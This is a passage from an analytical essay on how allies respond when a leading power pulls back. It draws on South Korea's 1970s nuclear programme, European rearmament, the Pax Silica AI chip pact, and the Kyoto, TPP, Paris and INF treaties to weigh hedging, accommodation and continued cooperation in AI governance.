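American diplomats began to suspect the programme in 1974, and by January 1975 the intelligence agencies had concluded that it existed. Washington approached both the South Korean government and its nuclear suppliers. Canada had been shaken by India's use of a Canadian reactor to make its 1974 nuclear device, and it made its reactor sale conditional on South Korea's joining the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty. Seoul ratified the treaty in April 1975. France did not object to losing the reprocessing contract as long as its supplier got compensation.

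Seoul resisted at first. In September 1975 its acting foreign minister told the American ambassador that the plant was for research and that Japan was doing the same. American officials then used South Korea's dependence on American finance to press Seoul. *Approach to South Korea on Reprocessing*, a White House memorandum by Lodal and Elliott, described a proposed warning that the plant could jeopardise a pending loan for the country's second American-built power reactor. Another American memorandum, published by the National Security Archive, reported that Congress was unlikely to approve the credits unless Seoul cancelled the plant. Park ended the talks with France in January 1976 and suspended Project 890 that December. American pressure also made his engineers accept a 180-kilometre limit on the range of their missiles.

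Historians differ on how much of this was coercion. Hayes and Moon mainly credit reassurance, including a huge American show of force after North Korean soldiers killed two American officers in August 1976. They also mention threats to the alliance and to the reactor programme. Choi sees a bargain in which Park used his young nuclear programme as leverage and gave it up for more American support. These explanations can all be true, and the programme's poor technical results made it easier to give up.

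In January 1977 President Carter ordered the withdrawal of American nuclear weapons and the 2nd Infantry Division from South Korea, and that September South Korea resumed work on longer-range missiles. In 1978 the CIA found no sign that the country had also resumed designing warheads. Carter reversed the troop withdrawal in 1979. Park's successor, Chun Doo-hwan, scrapped what was left of the nuclear and missile work in 1981 to win the Reagan administration's support.

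South Korea's efforts therefore rose and fell with American conduct, which is good evidence that withdrawal mattered. This evidence is not conclusive, because North Korean attacks preceded the troop cut and would have justified rearmament anyway. South Korea's archives also contain few documents on Project 890, so historians rely heavily on interviews and press reports, according to the Wilson Center's *Excavating South Korea's Nuclear History*. Seoul did not restart the programme when the United States removed its nuclear weapons from the South in 1991–92, though by then South Korea had a much stronger conventional army, and American troops were still there.

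The case also shows that a leading power can withdraw, fully or partly, and still block some of what its partner builds. Washington wanted South Korea to pay for conventional weapons but not to acquire plutonium. It could enforce that limit because it financed the reactors and had influence over the other suppliers. Its remaining troops also gave it leverage, since a threat to end an alliance works only if the partner still values the alliance. Washington had less control where another seller was willing. When it blocked the purchase of an American plant for making missile propellant, the South Koreans bought the manufacturing technology from a French company. The United States could similarly block parts of a national AI programme that runs on American chips.

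### European rearmament since 2022

Europe is the largest current test of this view. In 2014 the European allies and Canada spent 1.4% of their combined GDP on defence, according to NATO (2026). *Defence Spending* (2026), by the Estonian research centre ICDS, uses NATO's July figures to report that they expect to spend 2.53% in 2026, or about $634 billion, compared with about $850 billion for the United States. Both sums are in 2021 prices.

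At their summit in The Hague in June 2025, the allies promised to raise the total to 5% of GDP by 2035, with 3.5% of GDP for core defence, such as troops and weapons, and up to 1.5% for related purposes, such as protecting infrastructure and computer networks. Spain negotiated an exemption. If the European allies and Canada spent 3.5% today, their core budgets would total about $877 billion, more than America's. The related spending target is easier to meet. NATO's *Defence Investment Update* (2026) predicts that 17 allies will meet it this year, nine years early, probably because governments can count roads, bridges and cyber security they would have paid for anyway.

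The EU has also begun to borrow jointly for arms. Its Security Action for Europe programme, which member states approved in May 2025, allows it to borrow up to €150 billion on the markets and lend it to governments for weapons, mainly through joint purchases. Components from countries other than EU members and a few partners can make up no more than 35% of the cost.

Both Russia and the United States gave Europe reasons to spend on defense. The dates help separate their effects. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, when Joe Biden was president and firmly committed to NATO, while Trump returned to office in January 2025. The table combines NATO's annual figures with longer-term figures from CSIS's *What Does NATO Defense Spending Look Like Heading into the Ankara Summit* (2026).

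| Period | Real growth in European and Canadian spending | Average per year |
|---|---|---|
| 2014–2022 | 33% | just under 4% |
| 2022–2024 | about 28% | about 13% |
| 2024–2025 | nearly 20% | nearly 20% |
| 2025–2026 (expected) | 11% | 11% |

Growth in spending more than tripled after Russia's invasion, when American reliability was high by recent standards. If spending had stayed on its pre-invasion path, it would be about $200 billion lower in 2026 than NATO now expects. On its 2022 to 2024 path, it would be only about $20 billion lower. This rough comparison suggests that Russia explains most of the increase so far. It could understate Trump's effect, because growth might have faded after 2024 without American pressure, and some of the earlier growth may have been a response to his threats as a candidate against low-spending allies.

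The geography of defence spending also suggests that the threat from Russia is driving it. The biggest spenders in 2026, relative to GDP, are Lithuania at 5.33%, Estonia at 5.11%, Latvia at 4.92% and Poland at 4.68%, all of which border Russia. Germany plans to spend 2.69%, Britain 2.56% and France 2.22%, according to Income Magazine's *Cinci state NATO ar urma să cheltuie peste 3,5% din PIB* (2026). These figures fit poorly with the simplest free-riding model, in which small members should contribute least. The model can account for them if small countries near Russia value defence more, but then the threat explains most of the pattern. Doubt about Washington may also play a part, since the insurance argument implies that such doubt matters most to the allies in greatest danger.

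The effect of American signals is clearer in what governments promised in 2025 than in what they had spent. Trump demanded the 5% figure, although the summit declaration justified it by citing Russia and terrorism. Robinson (2025), in *Western Europeans Are Hedging on a Post-U.S. NATO*, credits both Trump and Vladimir Putin with strengthening Europe's resolve. In a survey by Robinson's institute, fewer than one in ten people in Britain, Germany and France were certain that the United States would defend them. Agreeing to Trump's number looks partly like accommodation. The EU loans are better evidence of augmentation because they limit foreign components, while Washington wants Europeans to buy American. The European Commission proposed the loans in March 2025, days after Trump's public quarrel with Ukraine's president in the Oval Office.

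### Pressure, delay and lost influence

Sceptics' best evidence is how allies responded to American complaints about their defence budgets. NATO's defence ministers set a guideline of spending 2% of GDP on defence in 2006, and its leaders repeated it in 2014 after Russia annexed Crimea. According to CSIS, only three of 27 members met it in 2014 and seven of 29 in 2022. Those eight years included Trump's entire first term and many of his complaints about free-riders. By 2025 nearly every ally had reached 2%, though NATO's revised figures put Albania, Slovenia and Czechia below it. Without a war nearby, American pressure seems to have led few governments to meet the guideline.

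Defenders of the view can reply that a leader who only complains has not withdrawn. In the free-riding example, the partner ignores the leader's appeals, and even a cut from 80 to 30, because it still has all the protection it would have bought for itself. The reply is fair, but it also means that Europe's rearmament cannot yet prove them right. The United States increased its own defence spending by nearly $59 billion between 2022 and 2025, more than any other ally, and the Pentagon did not announce a six-month review of its forces in Europe until June 2026. Europeans have so far responded more to Russia and the prospect of an American withdrawal than to an actual withdrawal.

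Even willing partners need years to turn money into usable forces. South Korea took most of the 1970s to build its arms industry, even with a dictator in charge and industrial conglomerates already in place. Europe's target date is 2035, and ICDS notes that many official sources expect Russia to be able to challenge NATO long before then. Robinson points out that European forces still rely on American transport aircraft and on American software in their weapons. Burden-sharing advocates usually answer that the leader should therefore leave gradually and announce its plans early. But a slow timetable works only if partners believe it, and Carter's reversal in 1979 gave allies a reason to wait and see.

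States can also waste money by each building their own version of the same equipment. France, Germany and Spain wanted to avoid this with a joint combat aircraft, the Future Combat Air System, but ICDS lists it among the major European projects that have now collapsed. If each country develops a replacement, they will pay for much of the same research more than once. Joint buying is the obvious remedy, and both the EU loans and NATO's latest multinational purchases encourage it. The Airbus tanker aircraft and Saab early-warning aircraft among the NATO purchases would reduce Europe's reliance on American support, but the American surveillance drones would not.

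Finally, the leader may lose influence over partners that need it less. Preble and colleagues warn that coercion will lead allies to hedge and move away from the United States. They worry less about partners that simply become stronger, since the United States would then have fewer dependants to fight wars for. But stronger partners are unlikely to give the help in other regions that some burden-sharing advocates hope for. In Preble and colleagues' survey, 79% of the experts wanted forces suited to defending their own territory or region, and only 5% wanted forces that could join American operations further away. Trump complained that Italy, Germany and France turned down American requests about the use of bases during the war with Iran, according to Kurdistan24's *NATO Reports 11% Rise in European Defense Spending as Trump Presses Allies* (2026). All three still depended heavily on American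 protection at the time, so dependence had not secured their cooperation either.

A loss of American influence would be most dangerous in the case of nuclear weapons. Among the experts in countries without the bomb, only 36% in Europe and 17% in the Indo-Pacific wanted their countries to build it. That reluctance could weaken if the American guarantee disappeared. In 1978 the CIA warned that fading confidence in American protection would strengthen the supporters of a South Korean bomb, particularly if American influence in Seoul also declined. A complete withdrawal would reduce both confidence and influence, giving a partner more reason to build the bomb and Washington fewer ways to stop it.

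## The view that dependent partners accommodate

A leading power that withdraws only partly keeps most of its influence. Its partners may trust it less, but they still depend on troops, chips and markets that they cannot replace and that it can cut off. On this view, they respond to doubt by giving the leader more of what it wants rather than risk angering it. Brookings' *Middle power AI agency* (2026) describes this pattern in AI. Japan and South Korea joined an American-led AI pact early, despite growing suspicion of Washington. Brookings says they did so because middle powers had built no framework of their own.

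### When doubt produces compliance

In the earlier insurance example, an expected penalty of 1 raised the cost of a hedge from 2 to 3, enough to deter a partner with 50% confidence in the leader. A 20% chance of a punishment that costs the partner 5 would be such a penalty. In general, once the leader may retaliate, a hedge pays only when

*p* × (1 − *r*) × *L* × *h* > *c* + *q* × *R*

where the left side is still the expected saving and *c* the price of the hedge, while *q* is the chance of retaliation and *R* the damage it would do.

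| Chance that the leader helps | Saving from a hedge that halves the loss | Worth 2? | Worth 3, with retaliation? | Saving from a hedge that removes a fifth of the loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 0.5 | No | No | 0.2 |
| 60% | 2 | Breaks even | No | 0.8 |
| 50% | 2.5 | Yes | No | 1 |
| 40% | 3 | Yes | Breaks even | 1.2 |
| 30% | 3.5 | Yes | Yes | 1.4 |
| 0% | 5 | Yes | Yes | 2 |

The threat of retaliation lowers the point at which the partner hedges from 60% confidence to 40%. Between those figures, the partner distrusts the leader enough to want to hedge but is deterred from doing so, and an observer could easily mistake its inaction for trust. The last column describes a partner with a poor substitute for the leader's help. Even if this partner had no confidence in the leader, hedging would save it only 2, so at a cost of 3 it would never hedge, however badly the leader behaved.

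To accommodate, a partner needs a reason to give something up as well as a decision not to hedge. Suppose that giving up something worth 1.5 would raise the partner's confidence from 50% to 70%, reducing its expected loss from 5 to 3. The partner would gain 2, which is more than it gave up. A partner that already had 90% confidence would have an expected loss of only 1, so it could gain at most 1 from the same concession and would refuse. Doubt therefore makes a partner more compliant, provided that compliance reduces its expected loss.

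The argument is weakest at that proviso. If the leader takes the concession without reciprocating and the partner's confidence rises only to 60%, the partner has given up 1.5 to save 1. The strategy makes sense only if the leader is unreliable at protecting its partners but fairly reliable at keeping deals with them, which is an odd combination. Defenders of the view can answer that partners often make concessions to avoid punishment rather than to secure help. A leader that has already imposed tariffs on its friends does not need their trust for its next tariff threat to work. After Trump cut the military exercises with South Korea, other allies had less reason to assume that he would confine his threats to trade.

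### Buying time

Gordon and Karlin, who both served in the Biden administration, argue in *The Allies After America* (2025) that America's allies are accommodating Trump because they have no "Plan B". They say most allies are trying to keep as much American support as possible until a more committed president takes office, and meanwhile flatter Trump, accept lopsided trade deals and pledge investments that they may never make. NATO's secretary-general, Mark Rutte, told Trump that Europe's higher defence spending would be "your win", and Japan's prime minister, Sanae Takaichi, promised to nominate Trump for the Nobel Peace Prize.

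Trade concessions are better evidence of how far an ally will go than compliments, which require little sacrifice. Japan, South Korea and the European Union accepted large increases in American tariffs and promised to invest heavily in the United States. António Costa, the president of the European Council, said in September 2025 that it would have been "an imprudent risk" to escalate a tariff dispute with a key ally while the EU's eastern border was under threat. This is unusually direct support for the accommodation view, because a senior official linked an economic concession to security fears. But Costa was also defending a one-sided deal, and a trade war would have hurt European exporters whatever happened to NATO.

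The Gulf states show how hard it is to tell what partners gain from concessions. Qatar gave Trump an aircraft, agreed to an "economic exchange" of $1.2 trillion and helped with his efforts to end the war in Gaza. It appeared to get something in return in September 2025, when Trump promised to treat an attack on Qatar as a threat to American security. But the United States had not prevented Israel from bombing Qatar earlier that month. Gordon and Karlin doubt that Trump would defend the Gulf states any more than he did in 2019, when he took no action after Iran struck a Saudi oil refinery.

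Kelly (2025), in *My Latest for Foreign Affairs*, an essay written with Paul Poast, gives a different reason for the allies' patience. In 2022 the two had examined the doctrine, defence spending and alignments of France, Germany, Japan and South Korea, and found that none had moved away from the United States during Trump's first term. Three years later they still saw no break, which they attribute mainly to how closely allied forces are integrated with American ones. An ally that wanted to fight alone would have to build its own satellites, communications and intelligence systems, which would mean higher taxes, cuts to social spending and perhaps conscription. They add that the United States is too far away to threaten most of its allies militarily. Denmark may be an exception, since Trump has talked of taking its territory of Greenland.

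Kelly and Poast think that buying time was a reasonable strategy in Trump's first term and that it worked, since Biden tried to repair the alliances. They don't expect it to work again. Trump's re-election convinced them that future Republican presidents will probably share his outlook, so even an occasional Democratic president could not make American promises credible for long. They expect allies to start hedging noticeably within about ten years.

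The disagreement matters because it determines whether delay is sensible. A government gains little from an alternative that takes ten years to build if it expects to have 90% confidence in Washington again by 2029. If it expects to stay at 50%, it will need the alternative eventually, and each year it spends placating Trump puts that off by another year. Accommodation also depends on the leading power staying. Kelly and Poast think that if the United States left East Asia, South Korea and Taiwan would probably strike a deal with China, since they would have no American protection left to preserve.

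### Pax Silica

The main AI case is Pax Silica, an American-led pact on the AI supply chain, including minerals, chips, computing capacity and models. It is not a joint safety commitment. The United States built it up in the same months that it turned down shared texts such as the A Coruña declaration, so partners that lost American support for one kind of AI cooperation were invited into another. These partners already had doubts. Scott (2025), in *Washington's Quest for AI Dominance*, wrote that even America's most ardent allies wanted to reconsider their options after the White House published a plan for American dominance in AI.

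Jacob Helberg, the under secretary of state for economic affairs, launched Pax Silica in December 2025. He had invited Japan, South Korea, Singapore, the Netherlands, Britain, Israel, the United Arab Emirates and Australia to a first meeting at the White House. According to Free Malaysia Today's *US moves to deepen minerals supply in AI race with China* (2025), Helberg called the strategy "America centric" and chose countries for assets such as important chip companies or mineral deposits. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump’s ‘Pax Silica’ needs to succeed* calls the pact more transactional than the Biden administration's supply-chain coalitions. At least three members have committed money from their sovereign wealth funds.

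Membership grew quickly. At a summit in Washington in June 2026, Helberg announced that the European Commission, Germany, Greece and the Netherlands had joined, and that Argentina, Chile, Costa Rica, Kazakhstan and Panama would follow that week (Jewish Insider, *State Department champions economic initiative uniting allies toward AI, tech collaboration*, 2026). By September, Brookings counted 24 signatories.

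The EU's entry was the most contested. France described the pact as an attempt to colonise Europe, according to The Next Web's *The EU signs up to Pax Silica, the US-led chip pact*, though Paris denied that it alone had held up the Commission's negotiating mandate. Sceptics worried that the EU would lose its freedom to set its own export controls and screen foreign investment. Germany, Italy and the Netherlands wanted a united front towards Washington and strongly favoured joining. Euronews' *The EU is set to join US-led chip alliance 'Pax Silica'* reports that the Commission consulted the State Department and then confirmed that the declaration was a political statement with no legal force. EU ambassadors authorised entry in early June. Verfassungsblog's *Binding Without Debating* (2026) criticises the lack of a European Parliament debate on the decision and of any published assessment of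 its effects.

After the EU had authorised signature of the declaration, an American export-control order led the AI company Anthropic to suspend its most advanced models for all users. This was a very clear warning about dependence on American technology, yet a Commission official signed the declaration in the United States less than two weeks later. The signing is good evidence for the accommodation view, but the decision came before the shock, and the non-binding text required little of the EU. The episode shows that the EU went ahead despite a sudden loss of confidence, but not that doubt made it join.

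Washington then considered demanding more from members. In July 2026 China's president, Xi Jinping, launched the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization, a rival body with 29 founding members, and promoted Chinese open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both groups. In August, Martina (2026), in *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*, described for Reuters a draft State Department letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement, a separate American text from the June summit. According to the draft, signing the Pax Silica declaration was a commitment which "cannot be held alongside membership in duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft was undated, and Reuters could not determine when the department would send it or whether officials would change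 it first. China's embassy in Washington replied that it opposed politicising trade and technology, according to a later version of the story (Reuters, *US to tell partners they must pick sides in AI race*).

Brookings points out that the draft never names China, so its wording could cover a joint AI programme run by, say, Germany, Japan and South Korea. Brookings also lists ways Washington could respond to such a programme, including licence conditions on advanced chips, tighter terms in cloud contracts and pressure through security relationships. A partner that read the leaked draft therefore had reason to raise both *q* and *R* in the formula, even if it never received the letter.

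The two groups' lists were already almost separate when Reuters published its story, so the small overlap between them does not show that the letter worked. Fear of Washington may still have helped keep them apart. Months earlier, Gordon and Karlin had judged that most Asian and European partners would probably stay out of groupings such as the BRICS, which includes China and Russia, because they differ too much from those countries and want to avoid a major crisis with Washington. Kazakhstan, the exception, is not an American treaty ally, and its signing with both sides was ordinary hedging between the great powers.

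### Did governments change their minds for economic reasons?

Governments may have concluded that secure mineral supplies, more chips and lighter rules would make their countries richer. If so, they would have moved towards the American position even with full confidence in Washington, and the move would not count as accommodation.

This explanation fits Pax Silica well. China has more than 90% of the world's capacity for refining rare earths and making permanent magnets. In October 2025 it announced tighter export controls on rare earths, then suspended them for a year. The *June EU Policy Brief* (2026) from SEMI Europe, the chip industry's European association, reports that China also tightened exports of gallium and germanium around the time the EU joined. A Commission spokesperson gave the security of semiconductor supplies as a reason for signing, according to Adnkronos' *EU, ‘Pax Silica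 signed, senior official at summit today’* (2026). Any importer of Chinese minerals had reason to want such a pact, regardless of its view of Trump.

The economic explanation is less convincing for the AI Opportunity Statement. MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026) summarises the statement as committing its signatories to pro-growth policies over strict regulation of AI. A government doesn't have to endorse Washington's views on regulation to get a steady supply of gallium. But the statement was largely symbolic, and a country without strict AI rules gave up nothing by signing.

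In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing some of the strict rules in the EU's AI Act. Requirements for high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, would apply by December 2027 at the latest instead of August 2026. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date would move from August 2027 to August 2028. Trump had threatened tariffs against countries whose digital rules he disliked, so the proposal looked like a concession.

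The details fit that reading poorly. The technical standards companies needed to comply were late, and the heads of dozens of large European companies had publicly asked for a two-year pause. The Act's obligations for developers of general-purpose models, which affect the leading American AI companies most directly, had applied since August 2025, and the Commission kept that starting date. If its main aim had been to please Washington, it would probably have started by relaxing those obligations. American pressure may have made the delay easier to propose, but European industry's complaints were enough to explain it.

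The G7's change of emphasis is just as ambiguous. In 2023, under Japan's chairmanship, the group agreed on a voluntary code of conduct for developers of advanced AI. At the 2025 summit in Canada, the leaders' statement on AI dealt mostly with getting public agencies and small businesses to use it. That suited the Trump administration, but also Carney's government, which wanted AI to raise Canada's productivity. At least one important partner, Britain, was moving in this direction before the new administration could ask it to. It published its own plan for AI-led growth in January 2025, a week before Trump took office and a month before it joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris AI summit's declaration.

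Canada accommodated the United States much more clearly less than two weeks after the summit. On 27 June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks over Canada's digital services tax, which fell heavily on American technology companies. Two days later Canada dropped the tax, just before the first payments were due. Ottawa had defended the tax until then, Trump's demand was explicit, and the reversal was immediate. Neither the AI Act proposal nor the G7 statement has all three features.

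### Telling a tactical yes from a real one

The main reply to the accommodation view is that partners can give in and hedge at the same time. A commentary in Lawfare, written after Trump threatened Denmark over Greenland, argues that coercion wins concessions but leads allies to protect themselves against further coercion. The two responses can even depend on each other. In the example, a concession that persuaded the leader not to retaliate would lower the cost of the hedge from 3 back to 2. The hedge would then save 0.5 more than it cost, so the partner would gain overall if the concession cost less than 0.5.

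Germany's conduct fits this description. It agreed to Trump's 5% target for defence spending, but only 8% of a planned $95 billion in arms purchases will go to American suppliers, according to Gordon and Karlin. In June 2026 it joined France in calling for European sovereignty in AI (Davies, *France and Germany call for European AI sovereignty at VivaTech*, 2026), and days later it was a member of Pax Silica. The Netherlands joined Pax Silica in June and then signed a joint text with France, *Franco-Dutch tech dialogue* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026), which calls for more European work on frontier models and for cloud services that protect sensitive data from other countries' extraterritorial laws. The European Commission announced its own signature as a contribution to the EU's "tech sovereignty" (*Commission signs Pax Silica declaration*, 2026).

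If every concession is treated as secret resistance, the hedging view becomes impossible to refute. The partner's later actions can help to show whether a concession was sincere or tactical. A partner that concedes sincerely delivers what it promised, gives up alternatives that the leader dislikes and keeps to the new policy once the pressure eases. A tactical concession tends to be vague or slow, and the partner keeps paying for its alternative. South Korea's pledge to invest $350 billion looked tactical because months of delay followed. But slow delivery can also have innocent causes, such as a lack of good projects, so continued spending on an alternative is the stronger sign.

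In November 2026 Washington made a further request of Pax Silica's members, asking them to widen the pact to cover economic security in general. Euronews' *Trump's upgrade of US-led AI alliance runs into European resistance* (2026) reported that EU countries objected to vague definitions, risks to their regulatory autonomy and the term "superintelligence". Three days later the United States and nine partners signed the San Francisco Declaration, which Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) reproduces. The signatories included Australia, Britain, Japan and South Korea, but not the EU or any of its members. The EU's agreement in June evidently did not commit it to accept later requests.

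Even the governments that signed the declaration kept some distance from Washington. The text uses the American term "super intelligence" throughout, but according to a footnote, some participants take this to mean "artificial intelligence". The declaration's working groups will be a better guide to those participants' intentions, because members will have to decide there whether to enforce technology controls together.

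If the State Department ever sent the draft letter, it would be asking countries to abandon something, and they would find it harder to give tactical answers. Kazakhstan would have to leave the Chinese-led organisation or risk the threatened exclusion. European governments would have to consider whether their own AI programmes were "duplicative". They had not treated them as duplicative by the end of July 2026, when the Commission invited bids for up to seven large AI computing centres, backed by up to €10 billion in public money. The Commission had signed the Pax Silica declaration five weeks earlier.

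## The view that the remaining partners keep the commitment going

After a leading power withdraws, a shared rule on AI lasts only if the remaining countries keep honouring it among themselves. New computing centres could make Europe less dependent on Washington, but they would not preserve the rule. Optimists think the remaining countries will often keep a commitment going if they still gain from it, somebody pays to run it and its rules let it work without the leading power.

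The idea comes from a debate about American decline. Hegemonic stability theory, developed in the 1970s, holds that an open world economy depends on one dominant state. Keohane's *After Hegemony* accepted that cooperation is very hard to organise but argued that it can outlast the dominant state where countries' interests overlap and suitable institutions exist. In 1985 Duncan Snidal published a formal model in which the dominant state's decline could even leave the group better off. Gowa's *Rational Hegemons, Excludable Goods, and Small Groups* replied that such critics of the theory overstated their case.

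An invented example shows how little the remaining partners can gain by continuing. Suppose a leader and ten partners agree to limit a dangerous activity. Restraint costs each partner 8. Every partner's restraint is worth 1 to each of the ten, and the leader's is worth 6. While the leader takes part, each partner receives 16, a net gain of 8. Without the leader, each receives 10, a net gain of 2. If the leader had also been paying running costs of 15, the partners would have to cover 1.5 each, which cuts their net gain to 0.5. They should still continue, but if one more partner left, the other nine would lose by going on.

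Each partner also has a reason to leave, because a partner that quits while the others carry on receives 9 and contributes nothing. The group can discourage this by reserving some benefits for members. It can also agree that nobody has any duties unless all ten take part, so a partner that quits receives nothing. But that rule makes every partner indispensable, so any of them can demand concessions in return for staying.

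### How often organisations survive

International organisations usually survive the loss of a big member. In *When do member state withdrawals lead to the death of international organizations?*, von Borzyskowski and Vabulas (2024) studied 532 organisations over the period 1909 to 2014. Economically powerful members left 51 of them, of which 44 survived and five died. The United States left 12 and later rejoined six. Von Borzyskowski and Vabulas write that none of the 12 died, but their list of cases includes the International Tin Council, which the United States left in 1982 and which had collapsed by 1990.

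Their statistical model associates a powerful member's exit with longer survival, but that result deserves little weight. The model covers only deaths in the year after an exit, and the estimate is so extreme that there were apparently none. About 0.7% of organisations died in an average year, so even if exits made no difference, we would expect fewer than one death after 100 exits. It is safer to conclude that such exits are rarely fatal. Exits by founding members look more dangerous, with an estimated risk of death about five times as high, but some of those organisations were already failing, and the founders may have left for that reason.

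Two cases in the study show why money and market share matter. The UN Industrial Development Organization lost a quarter of its budget when the United States left in 1996, but a development agency can still do some work with less money. The organization cut staff and restructured, the reforms persuaded Britain and Germany to stay, and Denmark and Switzerland promised extra contributions. A producers' group, by contrast, has little purpose once its largest producer has gone. The International Bauxite Association dissolved a few years after Australia, which mined 30% of the world's bauxite, announced its departure in 1991.

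Survival is also an easy standard to meet, since an organisation counts as surviving if it has three members, a secretariat and a meeting every ten years. Treaties with measurable duties are a harder test.

### Kyoto and the price of Russia's signature

The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 required industrialised countries to cut their greenhouse gas emissions to an average of about 5% below 1990 levels in 2008–2012. It would take effect only when 55 countries had ratified it, including industrialised countries that had produced 55% of that group's carbon dioxide emissions in 1990. The United States signed but never ratified, and President George W. Bush rejected the protocol in 2001.

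The United States accounted for 36.1% of the group's emissions. The other states had the remaining 63.9% and could lose only 8.9 points before falling below the 55% needed for the protocol to take effect. Russia had 17.4%, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya in *The Russian Federation and the Kyoto Protocol*, so the American exit gave it a veto.

The European Union, which led the rescue, made concessions in two stages, the first of which was to accept a weaker treaty. At Bonn in July 2001, the parties agreed to give Japan, Canada, Australia and Russia credit for carbon absorbed by their forests and farmland, which let them emit more than the original deal allowed. The Los Angeles Times (2001) reported that European governments had fought the idea because owners could later cut down the trees. At Marrakesh that November, the same countries and New Zealand held out until the last morning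 for further changes, according to the Earth Negotiations Bulletin. Russia's forest allowance also nearly doubled, from 17 million to 33 million tonnes of carbon.

The second concession concerned trade, not the climate. Russia promised at a summit in September 2002 to ratify the Kyoto Protocol "in the very near future" and then stalled for two years, while an adviser to President Putin compared the protocol to Auschwitz. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think the hostility was probably a tactic to win easier terms for joining the World Trade Organization. In May 2004 Putin said that the EU had made concessions in those talks and that Russia would speed up ratification. Russia ratified in November, and the protocol took effect on 16 February 2005, nearly four years after Bush had rejected it.

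Russia was giving up very little. It only had to keep its emissions from rising above their 1990 level, and by 1999 the collapse of Soviet industry had already taken them 38% below it. Russia could also sell its unused allowance. The American exit lowered the likely price of those sales by removing a large potential buyer, but it greatly increased what Russia could demand in return for ratifying.

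The countries that stayed in the Kyoto Protocol mostly did what they had promised. Shishlov, Morel and Bellassen (2016), in *Compliance of the Parties to the Kyoto Protocol*, found that 36 countries took part fully in 2008–2012. Nine of them emitted more than their limits and bought credits to cover the excess. The group would have met its overall target even without the surplus from the former Eastern Bloc.

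But participation in the protocol soon shrank. Canada withdrew in 2012, and Japan, Russia and New Zealand refused targets for the second period, which ran from 2013 to 2020. The amendment setting those targets took effect on 31 December 2020, the day they expired. Global emissions rose throughout, since the protocol bound neither the United States nor China, the two largest emitters. Kyoto is good evidence that the remaining partners can rescue a treaty and comply with it, though it gives little reason to think that doing so removes the danger.

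### Trade, Paris and missiles

The rules for entry into force explain much of what happened after other American exits.

| Agreement | Condition for taking effect | American share | Could the others meet it alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kyoto Protocol, 1997 | 55 countries, with 55% of industrialised countries' 1990 emissions | 36.1% | Yes, but only with Russia |
| Trans-Pacific Partnership, 2016 | All 12 signatories or, after two years, six with 85% of the group's GDP | About 60% | No |
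| Its replacement, 2018 | Six of the 11 signatories | None | Yes |
| Paris Agreement, 2015 | 55 countries, with 55% of global emissions | About 18% | Yes, and it was already in force |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Both signatories | One of two | No |

The Trans-Pacific Partnership was a trade agreement, so it shows how partners organise themselves rather than how they handle a shared danger. Trump withdrew from it on 23 January 2017. Since the original could not take effect without the United States, the other 11 countries, led by Japan, wrote a new treaty and signed it in Chile in March 2018. They kept the tariff cuts and most of the text. They suspended 22 provisions rather than deleting them, which made it easier for the United States to return. About half of these were on intellectual property, including long protection for new biological medicines that Washington had demanded. The new treaty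 took effect on 30 December 2018, and Britain joined in 2024.

The 11 cut tariffs only for members, so staying out hurt American exporters. Australian beef soon entered Japan at a lower tariff than American beef, and in 2019 the United States negotiated a separate deal with Japan to close the gap. Countries that leave a climate or AI safety agreement have much less reason to come back, because they still benefit from cleaner air and safer AI.

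Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave the Paris Agreement, but the agreement's notice rules delayed the exit until 4 November 2020. No other country left, and Russia joined in 2019. After the United States cancelled $2 billion of its pledge to the Green Climate Fund, which pays for projects in poorer countries, Germany, Britain and France each doubled their own pledges. In December 2020 the EU raised its planned emissions cut for 2030 from 40% to 55% of 1990 levels, while Brazil and Mexico revised their plans in ways that allowed higher emissions. The United States rejoined under President Biden in February 2021 and left again under Trump in January 2026, and still no other country had left.

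Staying in the Paris Agreement is weak evidence of continued commitment, because each government sets its own target and faces no penalty for missing it. A country that has lost enthusiasm can remain a member and do less. Nearly every member missed the February 2025 deadline for new targets, but the United States had given its second notice of withdrawal only two weeks earlier, so that notice can hardly explain the delay.

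European countries could not keep the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty going after the United States withdrew, because they were not parties to it and no promise among themselves could limit Russian or American missiles. In 1987 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to give up all their ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 kilometres, and they had destroyed 2,692 of them by 1991. The United States later accused Russia of deploying a banned missile, gave notice of withdrawal in February 2019 and left that August. European countries had gained more from the treaty than almost anyone, since many of the missiles had been aimed at them. In 2024 France, Germany, Italy and Poland agreed to develop long-range missiles of their own.

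### Proposals for AI

In *Davos 2026*, Canada's prime minister, Carney (2026), predicted that allies would hedge, but he wanted them to act together instead of hedging separately. He warned that countries which negotiate alone with a hegemon "compete with each other to be the most accommodating". He called for middle powers to form different coalitions for different problems and to invest jointly, which he said would cost less than "everyone building their own fortresses". On AI, he said Canada was working with like-minded democracies so that they would not have to choose between hegemons and "hyper-scalers", the giant cloud companies.

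The United States cannot withdraw from a coalition it never joined, so such a coalition avoids the problem that stopped the Trans-Pacific Partnership. But Carney named no institution or budget for AI, and his one sentence on the subject concerns dependence on foreign suppliers rather than safety. Middle powers could build a shared computing centre, as he seems to want, without agreeing on any limits on its use.

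Horowitz and Kahn offer a more specific plan for the military AI summits in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation*. They argue that the middle powers should keep running the summits and stop worrying about how far Washington and Beijing take part. The summits would offer practical help, such as training and shared advice on using AI safely, and could take over some of this work from an earlier American-led declaration on military AI. The evidence from other organisations is encouraging here, because the summmit process has not lost its founders. The Netherlands started it, and South Korea, Singapore and Spain have helped to host it. Its documents are also non-binding and easy to support. Even so, the number of endorsements fell from about 60 to 35 in 2026.

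Other proposals would create binding duties that take effect only once enough countries have joined. Campaigners against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, have designed a treaty for middle powers that would take effect once its signatories had at least 20% of the world's GDP and 20% of its population. Members would then stop exporting AI hardware and software to countries outside the treaty and restrict imports of their AI services. The penalties would increase with the danger of the AI those countries were developing, up to complete economic isolation. In the most extreme cases, members could claim a right of self-defence.

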